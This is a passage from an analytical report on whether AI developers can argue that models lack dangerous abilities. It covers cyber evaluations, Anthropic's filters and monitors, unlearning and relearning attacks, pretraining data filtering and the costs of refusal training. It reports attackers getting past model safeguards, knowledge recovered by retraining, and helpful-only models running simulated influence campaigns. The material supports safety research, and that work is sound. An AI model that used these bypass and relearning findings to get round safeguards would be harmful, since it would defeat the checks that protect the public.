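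These results may differ from those of the exploit tests because the Institute's networks depend more on general skills. The Institute builds them with outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so getting through them takes patience, planning and recovery from mistakes more than a new exploit. Opus 5 had gained those general skills. CyScenarioBench doesn't fit this explanation well, because it also tests long operations and Opus 5 was well behind Mythos 5 on it. Its nine scenarios with active monitoring may have been harder, or the difference may be partly noise.

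OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shows a similar pattern. The Institute tested it in April 2026 and found it about as good as Mythos Preview at cyberattacks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. It was the second model to complete the company-network simulation. In Anthropic's ExploitBench results, however, GPT-5.5 completed an average of 4.44 of the 16 steps towards a working exploit, compared with 9.90 for Mythos Preview. Unless refusals or Anthropic's set-up held it back, GPT-5.5 is much worse than Mythos Preview at building exploits, despite being nearly equal at attacking networks. Cyber skill is probably at least two abilities, and general progress seems to improve network attacks more readily than exploit building.

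The Institute also suggested that cyber skill may be a by-product of general progress in autonomy and programming. The Decoder reports this as an observed trend, but it is safer to say only that if general progress does produce cyber skill, developers should expect more of it whether or not they train for it. Opus 5 is better evidence for the idea than GPT-5.5 because its developer has at least said what it left out of training.

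### How Anthropic set the safeguards

Anthropic measured Opus 5's cyber skill and set its safeguards accordingly, rather than relying on the lack of cyber training to keep it safe. Sonnet 5 was much weaker than Mythos 5 and got protections like those of Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 on some tests, so Anthropic gave it nearly the same protections as Fable 5. A small detector monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which decides whether to block it.

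Anthropic loosened one restriction for Opus 5 by letting anyone ask it to look for flaws in source code, which Fable 5 blocked at the time. Opus 5 still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, because attackers often lack the source code and defenders usually have it. It also blocks penetration testing and exploit writing, though security professionals can apply for exemptions. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5.5, Its Most Powerful Model Yet* attributes the looser limits to Opus 5's weaker skill at exploits. According to thezvi, Opus 5's filters trigger 85% less often than Fable's. If training did partly separate cyber skills from other capabilities, the practical gain was that Anthropic blocked fewer legitimate requests.

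The safeguards change what users can get from the model far more than the training did. Turning on Opus 4.8's safeguards cut its CyberGym score from 78.8% to 1.0%. But attackers can get past some safeguards. Anthropic used an automated attacker to try to trick several protected models into completing short cyber tasks. It succeeded on 57% of the tasks with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. Opus 5 resisted about as well as Fable 5. In roughly 100 hours, one outside firm got Opus 5 to complete one task, using prompts written only for that task.

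A weaker model can also serve as part of a safeguard. When the filters on Fable 5 detect a cyber request, most interfaces send it to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8 does. This safeguard argument for Fable 5 relies on an inability argument for Opus 4.8, and it works only while the filters catch the requests. The filters flagged 407 of 410 ExploitBench runs on Fable 5, after an average of 27 turns.

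### The models after Opus 5

It is unclear whether Anthropic kept leaving cyber tasks out of training. Anthropic describes the training of Mythos 5.1 in the same general terms as it did for Mythos 5, and thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful change in the description for version 5.2. Either way, the models kept getting better at building exploits. Mythos 5.1 built 245 full Firefox exploits in 250 attempts. On ExploitBench, it built 222, up from 132 for Mythos 5.

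Opus 5.5 came out on September 22, two months after Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model equalled or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the card. The card's summary of cyber results doesn't repeat the statement that Anthropic had avoided cyber training. Anthropic may have changed its policy, or general progress may have made up for the lack of cyber training. Only the second explanation would show that leaving out cyber tasks had stopped working as a way to limit cyber ability. In July, thezvi had predicted that this would happen before long.

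Anthropic responded by tightening the safeguards. Opus 5.5 follows the same rules as Opus 5 about what to block, but its filters leave a wider margin for error and so block more harmless requests. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that most cybersecurity tasks go to Opus 4.8 instead. Constantin's *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) reports that Sonnet 5.5, released six days after Opus 5.5, was the first Sonnet with the cyber limits Anthropic had reserved for its best models. In November, Fable 5.2 was still passing blocked cyber requests to Opus 4.8.

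## Can hazardous knowledge be removed while related knowledge stays?

Anthropic trained Opus 5 without cyber tasks, but its training data probably still included a great deal about software flaws. A developer who wants a stronger argument that a model lacks a dangerous capability can target the knowledge itself, either by unlearning, which alters a finished model, or by keeping the model from learning it in pretraining. Both approaches can reduce scores on hazardous questions to close to guessing, but they also weaken performance on related subjects to some extent. Keeping the knowledge out during pretraining is usually harder to undo with further training. That matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download and alter their parameters.

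### WMDP and RMU

The usual test of hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP. Its first version, in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), has 4,157 expert-written multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. A public test of how to build a weapon would help attackers, so the questions cover knowledge that leads up to hazardous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms one part of it. The researchers held back 122 biosecurity questions that were too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, which suggests that the public questions are a reasonable proxy.

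A developer can learn more from a low WMDP score than from a high one, because a model without the hazardous knowledge probably can't help much with a weapon. A model that has the knowledge may still be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

The best-known unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), comes from the same group. As a model reads, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, its activations, which later layers use. RMU fine-tunes the model so that its activations on hazardous text become useless and its activations on other text stay as they were. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, write the loss as

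L = L_F + α L_R,

L_F = average over hazardous texts of Σ_t ‖M_updated(t) − c·u‖²,

L_R = average over harmless texts of Σ_t ‖M_updated(t) − M_frozen(t)‖².

M_updated(t) is the activation at token t in the model being trained, and M_frozen(t) is the activation in the original model. The vector u is a random unit vector, c sets how far to push activations in that direction, and α sets how much weight to give preserving everything else. L_F is smallest when every hazardous token produces the same arbitrary activation, c·u, which carries no information about the text.

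The first version of the WMDP paper tested a forerunner called CUT, which pushed activations from "expert" towards "novice" instead of in a random direction. On a 7-billion-parameter model, CUT lowered the biosecurity score from 65.5% to 29.3% and the cybersecurity score from 42.9% to 24.9%. Guessing would score 25% on either test. The score on MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, though it fell by about four points on a 34-billion-parameter model.

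The average hid larger losses in subjects close to the target. Scores in virology and computer security dropped sharply, while those in college biology and college computer science hardly changed. The harmless texts came from Wikipedia, so the training didn't show the model which parts of virology to keep. Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology and security texts for this purpose, but CUT worked better without them because training on such similar material made the model begin to relearn what it had lost. The researchers didn't try to unlearn chemistry because they weren't sure the benefit would outweigh the harm to general abilities.

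### Relearning

At first the knowledge seemed to be gone. Simple classifiers trained on the model's activations could barely recover the right answers. An automated search for jailbreaks broke the original 34-billion-parameter model within 50 steps, but after 2,500 steps it had produced only gibberish from the model that had undergone unlearning. Neither test involved training the model further.

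If an attacker retrains a model on the facts it unlearned and it then answers correctly, the retraining may simply have taught it those facts again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by using facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They unlearned all of the facts, retrained the model on some and tested it on the rest. If it got the rest right, the information must have remained in the parameters after unlearning.

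They also give an exact definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question (was the World Health Organization founded in 1948 or 1949?), θ the model's parameters after training, and U the unlearning procedure. U has removed the answer only if

I(U(θ), Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity tells you about another. In other words, had the true answer been different, the unlearned parameters would not have differed in any predictable way.

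Deeb and Roger applied three unlearning methods, including RMU, mostly to Llama 3 8B, at strengths that reduced its accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. They then retrained the model on 628 facts and tested it on another 157. Their recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts learned in pretraining, it was at least 88% with every method. Guessing gives 25% accuracy, which keeps the recovery rate above zero, but 88% is well above what guessing would produce. On historical dates, accuracy stayed high after retraining even when they had applied RMU so strongly that the model scored only 25% on the material it was supposed to keep.

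Facts that the researchers had inserted by fine-tuning were easier to remove. Two of the three methods left less than 35% of them recoverable. Tests in which a model is taught invented facts and then made to unlearn them can therefore make unlearning look more durable than it is.

Most unlearning hides knowledge instead of removing it, so by the definitions used here it supports something closer to a safeguard argument than an inability argument.

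### Why the knowledge comes back, and what newer methods improve

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, offer an explanation. They split a model's activations on hazardous biology text into principal components, ordered by how much the activations varied along each one. The largest components corresponded to general words such as "virus" and "outbreaks", and even to "the" and "in", rather than to anything specific to hazardous biology. On Llama-3.1-8B, the top 50 also accounted for 36.4% of the variance in activations on harmless text.

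The researchers then simulated an attacker who fine-tunes the model on similar text. Among the components they analysed, 34% of the attacker's change to the parameters fell in the top 50. Four existing unlearning methods had put 33 to 41% of their changes in those same components. These methods therefore damage general abilities, because the model also uses those components to process ordinary text. They are also easy to undo, because retraining naturally repairs those components. RepSelect damps the largest components before each update, so only about 6% of its change falls in the top 50 and most goes into directions more specific to the hazardous material.

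Across three models and five datasets, RepSelect always did best after retraining. It reduced the probability of the unwanted answers by 4 to 40 times as much as the best rival did, with a median of 10, and MMLU accuracy stayed within 1 or 2% of the original. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of biosecurity answers rose only from 0.017 after unlearning to 0.033 after retraining. An attacker who tailored the retraining to RepSelect recovered less than one who retrained in the ordinary way.

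The multiples somewhat overstate RepSelect's advantage. All methods had to stay within a strict limit on how much they disrupted the model on ordinary text. Within that limit, RMU hardly lowered the probability of the biosecurity answers even before retraining, so RepSelect's gain is divided by a number close to zero. The attacker also had only a few hundred texts to train on. And RepSelect was much less effective on tendencies than on knowledge. After retraining, the probability per token of abusive answers about animals was only 13% below the original model's. (Over a 50-token answer, that still makes the exact wording about a thousandth as likely.) Still, this is the best evidence so far that unlearning in a finished model can be more than superficial.

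Removing knowledge and changing tendencies seem to require different methods. Atil and colleagues found that an objective like RMU's reduced toxic language by only 2 to 3%, while one aimed at toxicity-related directions in several layers reduced it by 6 to 24%. This fits the view that inability arguments and propensity arguments depend on different parts of a model. For dangerous knowledge, their improved version of RMU best balanced forgetting and retention on three of four models. On the fourth, its combined score was zero, which almost certainly means that general knowledge had fallen to chance level.

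Unlearning can also change a model's dispositions. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced the random direction used in RMU with one associated with truthful answers. Two models trained this way lost hazardous knowledge and scored higher on a test of truthfulness. This side effect was deliberate, but an accidental one might be unwelcome.

In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) choose what the model should keep and train it to forget everything else. The model generates random text, and training flattens its predictions on that text until every next token is about equally likely. At the same time, ordinary fine-tuning preserves the chosen field. When that field was medicine, the success rate of jailbreaks on a small Llama model fell from about 52% to less than 1%, while the average score on four medical tests went from 36.7% to 36.1%. The method could suit a hospital's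 question-answering system, but it is no use to a developer who wants to remove only knowledge of weapons and keep virology, programming and history.

### Filtering whole documents

If a model never learns something, retraining cannot uncover it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the largest public test of this idea in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats.

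Their filter has two stages. The first flags any document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 biology papers. In the second, a small classifier determines whether to remove each flagged document. The whole process used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed everything the first stage flagged, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents.

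The filtered models did poorly on WMDP's biology questions but showed no measurable loss on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of threat-related text, an amount equal to about 0.05% of their pretraining data. Earlier defences had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

However, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that when the classifier used for this filter is set to catch 98% of the hazardous documents, its precision is only 44%. More than half of what it flags is harmless, and much of that is presumably legitimate biology. Good scores on unrelated subjects don't show how filtering affected related ones.

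Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then pretrained models on the rest. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to the random baseline, and the models kept their useful abilities. On a four-option test, where guessing scores 25%, that reduction would lower a score of 40% to 35%. The reduction is real, but too small to show that a model can't help with such weapons.

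It is hard to say how well filtering works in commercial models. Filtering made little visible difference to gpt-oss's biology scores. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, says that the big companies have the resources for such work but reveal very little about their pretraining.

### Filtering single tokens

A harmless news story may contain one sentence on how a virus spreads, and a filter that works on whole documents must keep or remove the entire story. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities, so the study used medicine as a stand-in for the hazardous knowledge and biology as the related knowledge to keep.

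To label the training text, the researchers used a tool that breaks a larger model's internal activity into features people can interpret. They counted a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, or if it adjoined such a token and showed some medical activity. They then trained a small classifier on these labels and used it to label the whole pretraining set. They tried two ways of filtering the medical tokens. The first let the model read the tokens but didn't train it to predict them. The second replaced them with a blank marker, so the model never saw them.

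Token filtering reduced medical knowledge as much as document filtering did, but reduced biology knowledge less. The 1.8-billion-parameter model scored around chance on two medical exams. It showed a small loss in biology and none in the humanities or other sciences.

The headline result is a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" for the largest model, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. This is the ratio

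slowdown = C / C′,

where C is the computing used to train the filtered model and C′ is the computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. In medicine, in other words, the filtered model was as good as an unfiltered one trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing. The slowdown grew steadily with model size. The exact figure needs some caution: the smallest of these models used roughly a nine-hundredth of the computing of the largest, so the calculation presumably extends the trend beyond the range they trained.

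The figure of 7,000 also does not mean that an attacker needs 7,000 times as much effort. When Rathi and Radford retrained the 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical papers, the model with blanked-out tokens needed 13 times as much text as the RMU-treated model to catch up with the unfiltered model. The model with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as much as the RMU-treated model.

When the researchers flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more text, but the model then loses more harmless knowledge too.

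### Can a filtered model still learn to refuse?

If filtering made refusals harder to teach, it would strengthen the inability argument but weaken the safeguard argument. There was reason to expect this, because earlier studies had found that models exposed to less toxicity in pretraining were harder to train to handle toxic requests properly.

Rathi and Radford trained their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model whose training data had medical tokens blanked out refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. The model that had seen the medical tokens but was never trained to predict them refused medical questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model trained without the medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical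 ones.

Their explanation is that a token-filtered model only has to distinguish familiar material from unfamiliar. Toxicity is different because an insult consists mostly of familiar words. They found some support for this inside the models. The filtered models could distinguish medical from non-medical text nearly as well as the unfiltered one, but were worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore train such a model to refuse everything in the missing field, but would struggle to make it answer questions about vaccines while refusing those about enhancing a virus.

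The test also used a small model and harmless consumer questions. It shows that a model can still be taught to refuse after the right kind of filtering, but not whether those refusals would withstand a jailbreak, because no one tried to trick the model.

### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

Shilov and colleagues train the model on hazardous text but control which parameters store what it learns. Their method, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), reserves a small part of each layer for the target field. When the model trains on a text labelled as hazardous, only the reserved parameters change. For some of the text labelled as harmless, the method switches off the reserved parameters so that the rest of the network learns to work without them. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

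The main benefit of SGTM is that it tolerates labelling errors. In a test on English and Spanish stories, the researchers tried to remove Spanish but left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. With ordinary filtering, the model would have learned from all of it. After SGTM, the remaining network was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. This is because once the reserved parameters begin to specialise in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changes those parameters rather than the rest of the network. In models of 8 to 64 million parameters, less Spanish leaked into the rest of the network as the models grew.

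SGTM also removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. It removed more biology than a strict filter that also cut medicine, chemistry and environmental science, and it kept more of those neighbouring subjects. Both the SGTM model and the strictly filtered model had to train on 92 million tokens of biology to return to the level of an ordinary model, compared with 13 million after RMU. SGTM needed about 5 or 6% more computing to reach the same general ability.

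SGTM yields two models from one training run. A company could give vetted biologists the version with the reserved parameters and everyone else the version without them. Anthropic has since described a related method called GRAM as a possible basis for this kind of access control. It developed GRAM with AE Studio, whose newsletter *CBRN risk mitigation with Anthropic* says the GRAM paper was a spotlight at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Anthropic has not applied GRAM to any Claude model or tested it at the scale of its best models.

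### Suppressing knowledge during pretraining

Filtering throws the hazardous documents away. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, use some of them to train the model in reverse. They too used medicine as the target and biology as the neighbour. First they removed the most medical documents, amounting to 20% of the text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps on what was left, they took one step that made the most medical of the removed documents harder to predict. In simplified form, that step is

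θ ← θ + cη∇L_medical(θ),

where θ stands for the parameters, η is the learning rate, c is the strength of the suppression and L_medical is the model's loss on the medical text. An ordinary training step has a minus sign and lowers the loss.

The table gives results for models with 1,030 million parameters. The first three columns of figures show how much each method raised the loss on exam-style questions compared with an unfiltered model, so a higher number means the model gave the right answers a lower probability. Selectivity is the rise in loss for medicine divided by the rise for biology. The last column shows how much medical text it took to bring the model back to the unfiltered model's level at predicting medical papers.

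| Method | Medicine | Biology | General knowledge | Selectivity | Tokens to recover (millions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 | 2.9 | 0.10 |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 | 3.0 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | +4.69 | +1.13 | +0.16 | 4.2 | 0.15 |
| Document filtering with suppression (DETER) | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 | 6.9 | 2.09 |

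Token filtering removed much more medical knowledge than document filtering did, but it also removed biology knowledge in the same proportion. RMU damaged medical knowledge the most, but was nearly the easiest to reverse. Compared with RMU, DETER damaged medical knowledge slightly less and biology knowledge about half as much, and took 14 times as much text to reverse.

Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU and suppression each on top of document filtering, so subtracting the first row shows what each added. RMU added 3.42 in medicine and 0.69 in biology, a ratio of about 5. Suppression added 2.82 and 0.15, a ratio of about 19. The second ratio is imprecise because 0.15 is small, but it suggests that suppression itself had little effect on biology and that the filter caused most of the damage there.

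DETER's selectivity also rose with model size, from 3.9 at 113 million parameters to 5.7, 6.8 and 6.9 in successively larger models. The researchers used gentler suppression in the largest model, so its score isn't directly comparable with the others.

How much knowledge a model initially loses is a poor guide to how long that knowledge will stay lost. Training procedures keep running averages of past adjustments, and in one experiment on the smallest model, Glarou and Jaggi let ordinary training and suppression share them. Loss then rose by 10.99 on medical papers and 25.60 on biology papers, compared with 0.47 and 0.57 when the averages were separate. Yet the model needed about the same amount of medical text to recover either way. An evaluator who tested only the finished models would have wrongly concluded that the version with shared averages was safer.

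All four methods fail against somebody who can train the model. The 2.09 million tokens that undid DETER are about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. But this measure may exaggerate how fast medical knowledge comes back, because a model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and vocabulary, without learning how to treat illness. On medical questions, the DETER model still scored lower than the document-filtered one when the researchers stopped, after much more retraining. By then the token-filtered model scored as badly as the DETER model, so DETER's advantage over token filtering is less clear than the table suggests.

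That difference in measures may also be why document filtering seems so fragile here but so robust in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, which tested a larger model's knowledge of biological threats. Recovery figures can be compared only within the same study.

### From medicine to weapons

Apart from O'Brien and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter models, the public pretraining experiments with detailed results used models of 1.8 billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than the models developers worry about. The trends with size are encouraging, but they could reverse in larger models. Rathi and Radford warn that a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through a filter.

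Removing medical knowledge is also an imperfect substitute for removing weapons knowledge. Medicine makes up a large share of educational text, and hazardous biology makes up very little. A developer would therefore have to remove less text to target hazardous biology, which should spare more of the related knowledge. But rare material is harder to find, and each missed document matters more.

O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on filtered data could still use threat-related information placed in the prompt, where a search tool might put it. Circuit breaking, which fine-tunes a finished model to scramble its processing of harmful text, helped prevent this. No combination of defences they tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied it with documents. In a later post, *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien worries that companies treat filtering as a robust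 solution for open-weight models, and expects that it won't stay robust as capabilities improve.

Filtering is more useful for a model that runs only on the company's servers, because outsiders can't retrain it freely and the company can screen the search results that reach it. The company could make an inability argument that the model can't help without outside documents, and a safeguard argument that screening keeps those documents out. Filtering may also make monitoring easier. Rathi and Radford suggest that a model without ready knowledge would have to reason at length about a hazardous question, which gives a monitor more to examine.

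Skills that depend on reasoning are harder to remove than facts. A model can't easily work out the properties of a particular virus it has never read about. But a model that has never read about software exploits may still be an excellent programmer, and it can study a program, guess at a flaw and test the guess. Removing that ability might also remove much of its programming skill. Deeb and Roger's test doesn't apply to such skills, because nobody can split programming into independent facts. Anthropic says some dual-use capabilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly, and calls this an open problem.

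The evidence on cybersecurity is limited. CUT and RepSelect lowered scores on WMDP's multiple-choice cyber questions, but neither study reports whether the models became worse at carrying out attacks. The most useful experiment would be to pretrain two versions of a capable coding model, one without security text, and compare how well each writes exploits when given the relevant documentation.

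## Does refusal training change what a model can do?

Teaching a model to decline requests is much easier than removing what it knows. Refusal training mostly leaves an ability in place and changes whether the model uses it. It can therefore support an argument that safeguards prevent misuse, but not an argument that the model lacks the ability. Refusal and ability aren't fully separate, because crude refusal training can lower reasoning scores and reasoning training can weaken refusals.

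### How refusal training works

The simplest form of refusal training is supervised fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with polite refusals. Developers often add reinforcement learning, in which people or another model rate the answers. This rewards the model for refusing harmful requests and for giving useful answers to harmless ones. Without the harmless requests, a model could get the highest reward by refusing everything.

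Nothing in this procedure rewards the model for losing a skill. Suppose a model refuses a task with probability r and succeeds with probability q when it tries. An evaluator who counts refusals as failures will measure a success rate of

s = (1 − r)q.

A model that refuses 98% of the time and would otherwise succeed 80% of the time scores 1.6%. A model that never refuses but succeeds only 1.6% of the time gets the same score. A model that always refuses scores zero, however often it would otherwise succeed.

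Filters outside the model cause the same confusion. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable 5. One counted every refusal as a failure, and the other included the answers that Opus 4.8 gave in its place. Neither set measures what Fable 5 can do on the biology and cybersecurity questions, because it refused nearly all of them.

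Developers therefore measure dangerous abilities on a helpful-only model, for which r is close to zero. Further training can undo refusals, so developers also have to assume that some attackers can bring r close to zero.

### Opus 5 with and without refusals

Anthropic's test of covert influence campaigns used both kinds of model. Anthropic placed Opus 5 in a simulation of several social media platforms, with tools for acquiring accounts, posting and tracking results, and told it to run a campaign lasting several weeks. The aim was to reduce turnout and enthusiasm for a candidate in one scenario and to inflame divisions between demographic groups in the other. The model had to find phone numbers and email addresses for new accounts, cope with bans and posting limits, and sometimes adapt to a new objective from its operator.

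The table gives median scores out of 32 for helpful-only versions, from eight attempts at the hardest level.

| Helpful-only model | Voter suppression | Polarisation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

Anthropic judged that Opus 5 was well below the level needed to run such a campaign on its own and that many steps would need substantial human direction, which is an inability argument. The fully trained Opus 5 refused to take part, which supports a safeguard argument. We can't tell from its refusals how well it would run a campaign, or from the helpful-only scores whether the released model would agree to run one.

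The inability argument held for less than six weeks before Anthropic reported that the helpful-only Mythos 5.1 had scored in the range associated with its "Tier 2" threshold. A Tier 2 model can run deceptive campaigns from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, and can win people's trust and change their beliefs without their noticing. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the model had nearly reached the test's ceiling and because Claude simulated the targets. The lower of Mythos 5.1's two scores was only 2.5 points above Opus 5's higher one, so Opus 5 may have been closer to the threshold than "well below" suggests.

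From Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1, skill at influence campaigns rose by five points or more in both scenarios, but the tendency to refuse barely changed. The fully trained Mythos 5.1 still declined to run the campaigns. On a separate set of malicious computer tasks, it refused 85.71% of the time, the same rate as Mythos 5, and it refused 90.3% of malicious coding requests, compared with 90.7% for Mythos 5.

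Opus 5.5 is a less reassuring case. Anthropic found that the helpful-only version of Opus 5.5 was better at influence campaigns than Opus 5. The released model handled long conversations about influence operations worse than Opus 5, and it refused malicious agent tasks less often than any other model in the comparison. Both arguments therefore weakened, although nothing in the results indicates that the gain in ability caused the change in refusals.

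Refusing is also easy in the campaign test because both scenarios openly break Anthropic's rules. A real operator would probably disguise the request. In other harmful-request tests, Opus 5's failures were mostly on requests presented as fiction, role-play or a mock-up. In one case, it refused to help with coordinated fake posting, but explained why in such detail that the user could have learned how platforms detect such posting.

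### Early measurements of the cost

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) compares GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which taught it to be helpful as well as to refuse. This training changed the model's behaviour a great deal, but its average score on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams barely changed, from 73.7% to 74.0%. The model did get worse at judging how likely its answers were to be right.

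Other early work did find losses, which researchers called the alignment tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the first study of it to Askell and colleagues in 2021. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), Lin and colleagues found that feedback training made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and question answering. The best remedy they tried was model merging, which combines the parameters of different versions of a model, but a small loss remained. These findings are compatible with the GPT-4 result, because an average over exams may not reflect a loss in translation.

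### Safety training and reasoning scores

Researchers found much larger losses when they trained reasoning models to refuse. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, a version of the ordinary model Qwen-32B-instruct that other researchers had trained to reason at length. They fine-tuned it with five passes over 1,000 safety examples, which came from either DirectRefusal or SafeChain. Every DirectRefusal example had the same short reasoning followed by a refusal, while the SafeChain examples contained long reasoning about the request.

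All figures are percentages. The last column is the share of 1,000 harmful prompts for which an automatic judge classified the model's answer as harmful.

| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Harmful answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary model | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 60.4 |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 0.8 |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 30.8 |

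DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered reasoning scores below those of the ordinary model on all three tests. SafeChain reduced harmful answers less and also did less damage to reasoning. In log-odds, DirectRefusal's effect on harmful answers was about 2.2 times its effect on MATH500 and 5.5 times its effect on GPQA, compared with 2.7 and 4.3 times for SafeChain. By this measure, the two datasets were about equally selective and differed in the size of their effects.

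Huang and colleagues' results on other models cast doubt on their conclusion that this kind of sequential training seems to involve an unavoidable trade-off. Fine-tuning a model called LIMO32B on SafeChain lowered its GPQA score by 8 points, while its rate of harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%. The model reasoned worse without becoming safer, so at least some of the loss comes from the fine-tuning itself rather than from learning to refuse.

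*SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax as the whole drop in reasoning performance J between the original parameters θ₀ and the parameters θ after safety training:

tax = max(0, J(θ₀) − J(θ)).

This attributes the whole loss to safety training, including any part that 1,000 harmless examples in the same format would also have caused. Huang and colleagues did not train a control model on such examples. The model saw the same short piece of reasoning thousands of times, so it may have learned to keep its reasoning short on every problem, including competition mathematics. Fine-tuning it briefly on long solutions would show whether it still had the ability. Until somebody tries this, the fall from 91.6% to 48.8% is weak evidence that refusal training destroys reasoning ability, though users would notice the drop either way.

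In one of the paper's examples, safety training made a model less able to comply with a request but no less willing. When asked for "the f word" in Spanish, the original reasoning model reached the correct obscenity after several hundred words of thought. After SafeChain training, the model still tried to answer but got the word wrong.

### Cheaper ways to train refusals

How much capability a model loses depends heavily on the training method. Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on a safety dataset called STAR-1. With supervised fine-tuning, the model became much safer and kept most of its score on competition mathematics, but its score on graduate-level science questions fell noticeably. Fine-tuning on two other datasets, one of them SafeChain, damaged reasoning more and improved safety little or not at all. Fine-tuning on STAR-1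 raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average safety score by 0.39, on a scale from 0 to 1, but raised that of IBM's Granite model by only 0.02.

In reinforcement learning on the STAR-1 data, the model wrote its own reasoning and answers, and the reward depended on how safe they were. This training improved safety and slightly raised the model's score on AIME24, a mathematics test. The test has only 30 problems, so the rise may be noise, but there was no sign that the training reduced mathematical ability.

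This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that a model forgets less when it learns from text close to what it would have written itself. Huang and colleagues suspected a similar effect when training on SafeChain, whose examples came from a larger DeepSeek model, lowered a related DeepSeek model's GPQA score by only 1 point. *ThinkSafe* (2026) applies the idea by fine-tuning a model on safety examples it generated itself, under a prompt that steered it towards refusing. The paper reports a favourable balance between safety and reasoning on two families of models.

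*SAVeR²* uses fine-tuning only as a warm-up, then switches to reinforcement learning with GRPO. It trains on requests of moderate difficulty because, under GRPO, a model learns nothing from requests it always or never handles correctly.

Developers can also train for reasoning and refusals in the same stage. Huang and colleagues note that DeepSeek's last stage of training for R1 was meant to make the model more helpful and harmless while refining its reasoning. R1 reasoned very well, but other researchers reported that automatically generated jailbreaks worked on it every time. Without a version of R1 trained for reasoning and refusals in strict sequence, we can't tell whether combining them protected its reasoning or weakened its refusals.

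### Reasoning training can weaken refusals

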